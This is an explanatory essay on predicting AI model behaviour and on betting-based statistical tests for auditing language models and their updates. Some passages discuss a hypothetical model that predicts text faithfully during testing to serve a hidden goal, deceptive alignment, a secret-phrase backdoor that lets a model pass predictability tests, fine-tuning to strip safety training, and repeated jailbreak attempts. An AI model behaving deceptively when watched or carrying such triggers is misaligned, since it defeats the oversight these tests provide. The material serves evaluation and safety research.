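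In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The observer knows how often each treatment works for patients at each blood pressure level. The hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Before this change, 40 percent of patients had that level, and among them A worked for half and B worked for all.

The observer has no data on how the other 60 percent would respond to A or B at the new level, and the AI could believe either of the following:

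| Share of patients for whom the treatment works | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 percent who already had this level | 50% | 100% |
| The other 60 percent, first possible belief | 0% | 67% |
| The other 60 percent, second possible belief | 100% | 0% |
| All patients, first possible belief | 20% | 80% |
| All patients, second possible belief | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. An AI with the first belief will choose B, and one with the second will choose A.

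The patients with known responses give B an advantage of 20 percentage points, measured as a share of all patients. The others could add or subtract up to 60 points, so B's overall advantage could be anywhere from −40 to 80 points. In general, the observer can rule out A only if B's known advantage is greater than the share of patients whose responses are unknown. In a case like this one, that requires more than half of the patients to have already had the new blood pressure level.

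The observer can predict the AI's choices better by watching it in several environments, or by knowing more about what causes what. Predictions get worse if the assumptions are only roughly true. In one of Bellot and colleagues' calculations, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 to −55 points if the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, and to −64 if the AI pursues a goal closely related but not identical to the one the observer measures. If the observer and the AI know that something about the patients will change but not how, the observer can't use the record to rule out any choice.

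We also can't tell from the same record whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour in the original environment is compatible with this belief.

These worst-case results show that an observer can't be certain, but a bettor doesn't need to be. If most medical AIs with this record hold the first belief, betting on B will make money on average. However, the bettor can't learn from the record how common each belief is. That requires other evidence, such as tests of similar systems, knowledge of how the AI was trained, or study of its internal workings.

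### A licence that depends on prediction

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed that developers should have to show that they can predict their models. A government would give them a set of new prompts, and they would have to state the model's probabilities for the next token. They couldn't run the model or use other AI systems they couldn't predict in the same way. They would not get approval if their average error exceeded a fixed tolerance.

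Developers would have to predict the model's probabilities, not which token it would draw. If the model gave heads and tails equal probability, they would pass by saying so. The tolerance also limits how much a bettor could win. Suppose we measure error as the relative entropy between the model's probabilities and the developers' forecast, and set the tolerance at 0.1 bits per token. Someone who knew the model's probabilities and bet at the developers' odds could then double their capital no faster than about once every ten tokens.

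Turner thought developers could make such precise predictions only if they understood the model. The rule would reward companies for building more predictable models and for researching how models work. It would also apply to a model that a developer described as a slight modification of an approved one, since the developer could easily pass again if the description was true.

The most obvious objection is that nobody could pass the test. Turner himself thought that passing with even a two-layer model of 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort and a research breakthrough. He suggested starting with a looser tolerance and tightening it over time. A commenter pointed out that a strict rule could ban even a program that reads handwritten digits, because its guess on a badly drawn 9 depends on details of its training.

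Others doubted that passing would show a model was safe. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* argues that developers who can predict a model in situations they can test may still fail to predict it in the situations that matter most, which they can't test. In the comments, a critic imagined a superintelligent model that predicts text faithfully during testing because this serves some hidden goal. Developers could forecast it well by assuming it was an excellent text predictor, and their forecasts would fail only when the model saw an opportunity to act against them.

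Turner replied that precise forecasts would reveal something about a model's internal workings, but he agreed that the test couldn't be sufficient by itself. He suggested a harder version in which developers also predict what happens when someone edits the model's internal activations, because knowing ordinary text wouldn't be enough to predict that. In 2024, he withdrew his endorsement of the proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well during training to pursue other goals later.

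I think the critics were right that passing the government's test isn't sufficient, and their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. As one commenter noted, a dishonest developer could train a model to be simple and predictable unless a prompt contains a secret phrase. The model would pass the test, and no number of ordinary prompts would reveal the problem. A similar problem can arise without dishonesty, as in the medical AI example, because two systems can behave identically under all the tested conditions and differently afterwards.

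In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests a milder test. Developers would see the results of some evaluations and then predict whether the model would succeed on others. If they predicted badly, a regulator could ask for more testing or closer monitoring, or block the model's release.

If a model fails 90 percent of the tasks, a developer who always predicts failure will be right 90 percent of the time, even with a poor understanding of the model. Chan treats accuracy close to 50 percent on yes-or-no questions as the sign of poor understanding, so this developer would pass his test. He also suggests comparing developers with outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. This is a better standard and is easy to turn into a bet. The outsiders' forecasts would set the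 odds, and developers would have to win money at those odds to show that they knew more.

Chan doubts that testing how well developers predict their models is always worthwhile. A developer who is unsure how a model will behave could run more evaluations without predicting the results first. If everyone is equally bad at predicting models, testing each developer separately will add little.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

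In Turner's test, developers predict each step of a model's output, which may be the wrong target when the model is more capable than they are. A chess amateur who could always predict a world champion's next move could play as well as the champion. Amateurs can't predict those moves, but they can predict that the champion will beat another amateur. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

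Someone who correctly gives a chess champion a 99 percent chance of winning can gain 0.92 doublings per game by betting on the result at even odds. The same person might lose money betting on individual moves at odds set by a good chess program. As a player becomes more capable, the result becomes easier to predict, although the moves may become harder to predict. This argument doesn't cover someone who can run an exact copy of the player.

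*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also prefers predicting whether an output will be good to predicting the output itself, and argues that this predictability should take priority over performance. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with two systems for detecting pedestrians. One always works during the day but often fails at night. The other is better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because a human driver can take over after dark.

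This goal is more achievable than Turner's, requires less understanding of the model, and gives operators something they can use immediately. But an assessor might learn that a model does badly on long legal questions without anyone knowing why, so the assessor's forecasts may stop working when the questions or the model change. An assessor can also learn only from outcomes that someone has checked, so it can't train on a model's advice if nobody can tell whether the advice was good.

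The paper also mentions prediction markets as an underexplored way to forecast AI systems. In these markets, many people bet on a future event, and the prices reflect their combined opinion.

### Who benefits from predictability

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a program for predicting which inputs will cause harmful outputs could help attackers exploit them. They expect it to help defenders more, because defenders can use the same predictions to fix the weaknesses before release.

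Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that unpredictability can hinder attackers. They consider people who can influence a model only through the text and examples in a prompt, and show that in some cases nobody can calculate, even approximately, how many mistakes the model will make when it responds to forbidden requests. This makes it hard for an attacker to write a prompt that breaks the model's safety training in a predictable way. Responsible users could still test the model and repair its failures, as long as the examples of safe responses used to train it stay hidden from attackers.

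This protection is limited, because an attacker may not need to know in advance which attempt will work. By the 3/n rule, an attack that works 2 percent of the time will very probably succeed at least once in 150 independent attempts. Unpredictability helps more when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or when the operator notices repeated failures and blocks the user.

Predictability doesn't make a model safe either. One of Turner's commenters pointed out that his rule, read literally, would let developers release a model they could reliably predict would cause harm. Turner answered that the test was meant only to show predictability, and that regulators would need other tests for safety. For example, a model that gives everyone who asks working instructions for a weapon is easy to forecast, but the forecast prevents harm only if someone uses it to block the requests or withdraw the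 model.

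## How are betting tests used to check models in practice?

Evaluators already use betting tests on language models, mostly to check whether a model's behaviour has changed, how accurate it is, or whether an update made it worse. No established benchmark seems to score models by how much money a bettor makes from predicting their outputs, but the existing tests contain most of the parts such a benchmark would need.

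### Has the model's behaviour changed?

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting test for changes in a model's behaviour. A regulator could use it to check, through the provider's interface, that a model still behaves as it did when it was approved. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new tasks could use it to check whether the model has also become more toxic. The baseline hypothesis is that the behaviour has changed by no more than a chosen tolerance.

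The test sends each prompt to both the old and the new model. A scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on the scores from earlier prompts, then turns each score into a number that determines the bet. If the old model's reply scores b and the new model's scores b′, the bettor's capital changes by a factor of

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε),

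where ε is the tolerance. The test raises an alarm if the capital reaches 20 units, which by Ville's inequality keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Otherwise it retrains the network on all the scores so far and moves on to the next prompt.

If the two models' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the numerator averages one. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε). The bettor therefore can't expect to profit from a change within the tolerance.

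For example, suppose the network has learned that the new model is more toxic, and φ is 0.2 for harmless replies and −0.2 for toxic ones. Ignoring the tolerance, the bettor gains 40 percent when only the new reply is toxic, loses 40 percent when only the old one is, and otherwise breaks even. If only the new reply is toxic on 30 percent of prompts and only the old one on 15 percent, the bettor typically reaches 20 units after about 123 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it takes about 146 prompts.

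With a larger tolerance, the test can miss a change that exceeds it. If the network's values can't go beyond ±0.2, the distance between these two models is 0.06. With a tolerance of 0.03, the test deducts about 3 percent of the bettor's capital on every prompt, but even the best stakes earn only about 2.6 percent. The proof that the test eventually detects every change above the tolerance assumes that the network's bets earn more than this deduction. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a change is within the tolerance just because the test raises no alarm.

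Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, from the Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral families, to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When both sets of replies came from the same unaltered model, the test gave a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time.

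One tolerance, 0.0038, was based on how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 that had been fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic of these, tuned on tasks such as describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. In a separate test of translation quality, 100 samples were nearly always enough to distinguish Llama 3 from Aya 23, a stronger multilingual model.

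Richter and colleagues recommend running the test before a full evaluation, as a screen that uses few resources. The test isn't designed to find changes that show up only on rare prompts, such as a backdoor that a secret phrase activates.

### Watching many behaviours at once

An auditor may want to monitor ten languages or ten groups of users, with a separate betting account for each. The usual precaution against false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, is to raise an alarm only when one account reaches ten times the ordinary threshold. This wastes evidence when many accounts have each made a little money. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares the correction with averaging the accounts, multiplying them, and splitting the starting capital equally between those two methods.

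| Capital in ten accounts | Average | Product | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has 400 units, the others have 0.5 | 40 | 0.8 | 21 |
| All have 1.5 units | 1.5 | 58 | 30 |

With a threshold of 20 units, the average detects only the single large problem, and the product detects only the widespread small one. Splitting the capital detects both. The Bonferroni correction, which requires 200 units in one account, misses the widespread small problem.

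Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 250 data streams. When 75 percent of the streams were faulty, the split method typically raised an alarm within 50 rounds, well before the average or the Bonferroni correction. When only about 1 percent were faulty, the split method was nearly as fast as those two, while the product hadn't raised an alarm after 1,000 rounds. They also tested a medical image classifier on ten groups of images, but not a language model.

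Multiplying the accounts is fair only if the streams are independent. If an auditor scores the same replies for toxicity and for rudeness, the two accounts will tend to rise and fall together, and multiplying them counts some of the evidence twice. Averaging the accounts is fair even when the streams are dependent.

### Measuring accuracy with fewer questions

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. They use earlier models' results to predict how likely the new model is to answer each question correctly. They then rule out possible accuracies by betting, as with the rule for guessing coin flips, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the remaining range is narrow enough.

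One of their rules picks questions to rule out both ends of the remaining range as fast as possible. In synthetic tests with 500 questions, this often did no better than picking at random, and no rule was best in every case. The problem is that when a rule rarely picks a question, the answer to that question has to count for more, to represent the times it was skipped. One surprising answer could then bankrupt the bettor, so every stake has to stay small.

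Hsu and Shekhar call the paper preliminary and compare their methods with one another rather than with a fixed-size sample. With a fixed-size sample, a conventional 95 percent confidence interval ten points wide would require about 220 of the 500 questions if the model's accuracy were near 50 percent.

### Is the update worse?

Checking whether an update makes a model less accurate can be much cheaper than measuring either version's accuracy, because questions that both versions answer the same way don't affect the difference between them. If the versions give different answers to 3 percent of questions, their accuracies can't differ by more than three percentage points, whatever the right answers are. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) uses this limit to approve some updates without paying anyone to check an answer. For example, if two versions give the same answers to 59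 randomly chosen questions, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the update lowers accuracy by less than five points.

If the versions disagree too often for that, the method needs labels (people's judgements of whether an answer is right), but only for a sample of the disagreements. Balachandran tested it on 785 pairs of old and new models. It approved 56 percent of the harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 when labelling questions regardless of whether the versions agreed. Only 70 of the pairs were language models, all small and fine-tuned to classify text. The method helps less with free-form answers, because two versions rarely use exactly the same words.

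In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) reduce the number of labels further by using another language model as a judge. For every prompt, the judge estimates the chances that only the new version is right, that only the old one is right, and that the update made no difference. Averaging these estimates gives a predicted change in accuracy, and human labels on some of the prompts correct it. The test stops when there is enough evidence that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance of its old value.

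Labeling prompts less often when the judge is confident about them causes the same problem that Hsu and Shekhar found. Suppose the judge is nearly certain that only the new version is right on a prompt, and the test labels that prompt a tenth as often as it would by choosing at random. Its label then counts ten times as much. If the judge is completely wrong, the estimated change in accuracy for that draw falls by about 20, on a scale where 1 means that the old version was always wrong and the new one is always right. The bettor must be able to survive a drop this large even if it never happens.

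If the real improvement exceeds the tolerance by five points, a bettor with this restriction typically needs at least 1,470 draws to reach a decision. That minimum would fall to 144 if the test labelled the prompt as often as random choice would. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the chance of labelling each prompt at least proportional to how far its result could fall short of the judge's prediction.

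In their hardest simulation, the new version was seven points more accurate, the tolerance was five points, and the two versions answered all 3,000 prompts differently. Their method needed an average of 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84 percent accurate and 518 with one that was 99.9 percent accurate. A standard design that concentrates on uncertain prompts needed more labels as the judge improved, from 1,426 with a 93 percent accurate judge to 2,743 with the best one.

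Zhou and colleagues compare their method only with other sequential ones. By my calculation, a conventional test without a judge would need about 1,400 labels in this simulation for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The betting method saves no labels with the weaker judge and nearly two-thirds with the best one, so most of the saving comes from the judge rather than from being able to stop early. But unlike the conventional test, it keeps going until it reaches a decision and doesn't require the evaluator to guess the size of the improvement beforehand.

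They also replayed real updates, such as the change from ChatGPT to GPT-4, on questions with known answers. The other methods needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many labels on average on one collection of questions, and 1.4 to 9.5 times as many on another, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. None of the methods made a wrong decision in 28,800 runs.

A developer who tests updates every week will eventually approve a bad one by chance. Balachandran's method can divide a single error allowance among all future updates. Zhou and colleagues suggest a rule that instead limits the expected share of false findings. For example, with 100 updates and a limit of 5 percent, the developer could accept ten findings if each had a capital of at least 200.

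### Betting on predicted labels

In Zhou and colleagues' method, a bad judge wastes labels but doesn't cause false alarms, because the human labels correct its mistakes. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) rely more heavily on the judge in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*. At each step, they train a predictor on a few human labels, apply it to answers that only the judge has scored, and bet on the predicted labels.

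To make the bet fair, they draw 128 similar batches from the old model's record and repeat the procedure on each one. Each batch, including the new one, gets a score that rises with the number of answers predicted to be right. The bettor's capital is multiplied by 129 times the new batch's share of the total score. If the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, all 129 batches have the same expected share, so the multiplier averages one. If the new batch scores 10 percent above the average of the others, the bettor gains about 10 percent.

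Tenzer and colleagues compared two small models on mathematics problems. Each step used 10 human-style labels, taken from the answer keys, and either 10 or 60 judge-scored answers. Adding their bets to a mixture of existing tests made the mixture more likely to detect that the second model was better. The gain was smaller with 60 judge-scored answers, because those already gave the existing tests a lot of information. The researchers report the chance of detection at each step, not the number of labels saved.

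This method requires the judge to be equally accurate on both models. Suppose both models are right 70 percent of the time, and the judge approves 90 percent of right answers from either. If it also approves 10 percent of the old model's wrong answers but 20 percent of the new model's, it will approve 66 percent of the old model's answers and 69 percent of the new model's. A bettor could profit from this difference even though neither model is better.

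This could matter in the experiment, because the judge and the new model both came from the Qwen2.5 family, while the old model was based on Llama 3.1. The judge marked an answer right if it matched its own, so errors that the two Qwen models shared would count as correct.

### A protocol for betting on predictability

An evaluator can adapt these methods to measure how predictable a model's outputs are. The following protocol is a construction from their parts, not a published method:

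1. Define what counts as one output, list the possible outputs and state the baseline odds. Decide how to treat refusals, for example by returning the stake.
2. State what the evaluator can see (transcripts, token probabilities, weights or the seed), how many earlier outputs they have studied, and how much computing time they have for each bet.
3. Choose the betting strategies and divide one unit of capital among them. Before drawing any test outputs, give the code and the shares to a third party.
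4. Record each stake before requesting the output.
5. Log every request, including failed ones, with its time, prompt, settings, reported model version, stakes and result.
6. After each output, multiply the capital in each strategy's account by the factor that its bet earned. Add up the accounts to get the total.
7. Report the total, the average growth per output, and the final capital of every strategy, including those that lost.

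A betting strategy's code has to stay fixed, but the strategy can still learn from the outputs as they arrive and change its forecasts. For bets on whether answers are right, one strategy could be an assessor like those in PredictaBoard.

Suppose an evaluator splits one unit equally among three strategies and bets at even odds on 60 coin flips from separate calls to a model. The model gives 45 heads and 15 tails, and its answer differs from the previous one 22 times.

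| Strategy | One unit would have become | The third of a unit became |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecast 75 percent heads | 2,560 | 854 |
| Always forecast a 75 percent chance of a switch | 0.00000005 | almost nothing |
| Learn the share of heads with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator | 263 | 88 |

The evaluator should report a total of about 942 units, or 0.165 doublings per flip. Reporting only the best strategy's 2,560 would exaggerate the evidence nearly threefold. The losing strategy's result also shows that the model didn't alternate as GPT-4 did when it wrote its flips in one reply.

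Balachandran's method produces a similar record for each update, with the tolerance, the confidence level, the verdict, the number of labels and the stopping time. He proposes using these records as evidence for the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after high-risk systems go on the market. A record of predictability would also need to state what access the evaluator had.

### Outputs that the evaluator leaves out

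An evaluator may choose the next prompt based on earlier outputs, but they can't look at an output and then decide whether it counts. Suppose an evaluator requests two flips of a fair coin for each prompt and records heads if either flip lands heads. They will record heads 75 percent of the time, so a bettor who forecasts 75 percent heads will typically reach 20 units after about 23 prompts, even though the coin is fair.

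The same thing can happen less obviously when a program retries failed requests. If a model often explains at length why it chose tails, and long replies are more likely to time out, retrying the requests that time out will increase the share of heads. Others can check for this in the log of failed requests. An evaluator can also test the retries directly by treating "no usable answer" as a possible output with its own odds.

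### Caches and silent updates

If a provider returns stored answers to repeated prompts, a hundred calls might produce only one random draw. A bettor who expects repeats will then win almost every time without learning much about the model. The evaluator can avoid most caches by adding an irrelevant reference number to each prompt. The numbers could also change the answers, so the evaluator should include them in the prompts declared at the start.

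Providers can also replace a model without telling anyone. To check for this, an evaluator can save some early replies and use the test by Richter and colleagues to compare them with later replies to the same prompts. If the prompts ask for coin flips, the evaluator could score heads as 1 and tails as 0. This would detect a change in the share of heads, but not a change from independent flips to strict alternation if half were still heads. To detect that, the evaluator would have to score pairs of consecutive flips.

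### When another model keeps score

An evaluator can bet on a coin flip or a multiple-choice answer without needing a judge to settle the bet. Bets on whether a reply is polite, harmful or correct usually need a judge, in which case they measure how well the evaluator predicts the judge's verdicts. An evaluator who knows that the judge prefers long answers could profit without knowing anything about the quality of the answers.

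Judges can also change during a test. If an evaluator scores the old model's replies in January and the new model's in June, an update to the judge in between can look like a change in the model. Richter and colleagues avoid this by scoring both models' replies at every step. An evaluator who has only saved replies from the old model should score them again along with the new ones, without telling the judge which is which.

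Zhou and colleagues allow the judge to change between draws, as long as it makes each prediction before anyone sees the label. They can also adjust the judge's probabilities using the labels collected so far. When a simulated judge was extremely overconfident, the test needed nearly twice as many labels without this adjustment. An evaluator who can't afford many human labels should at least collect some for both models being compared, to check that the judge makes similar mistakes on each.
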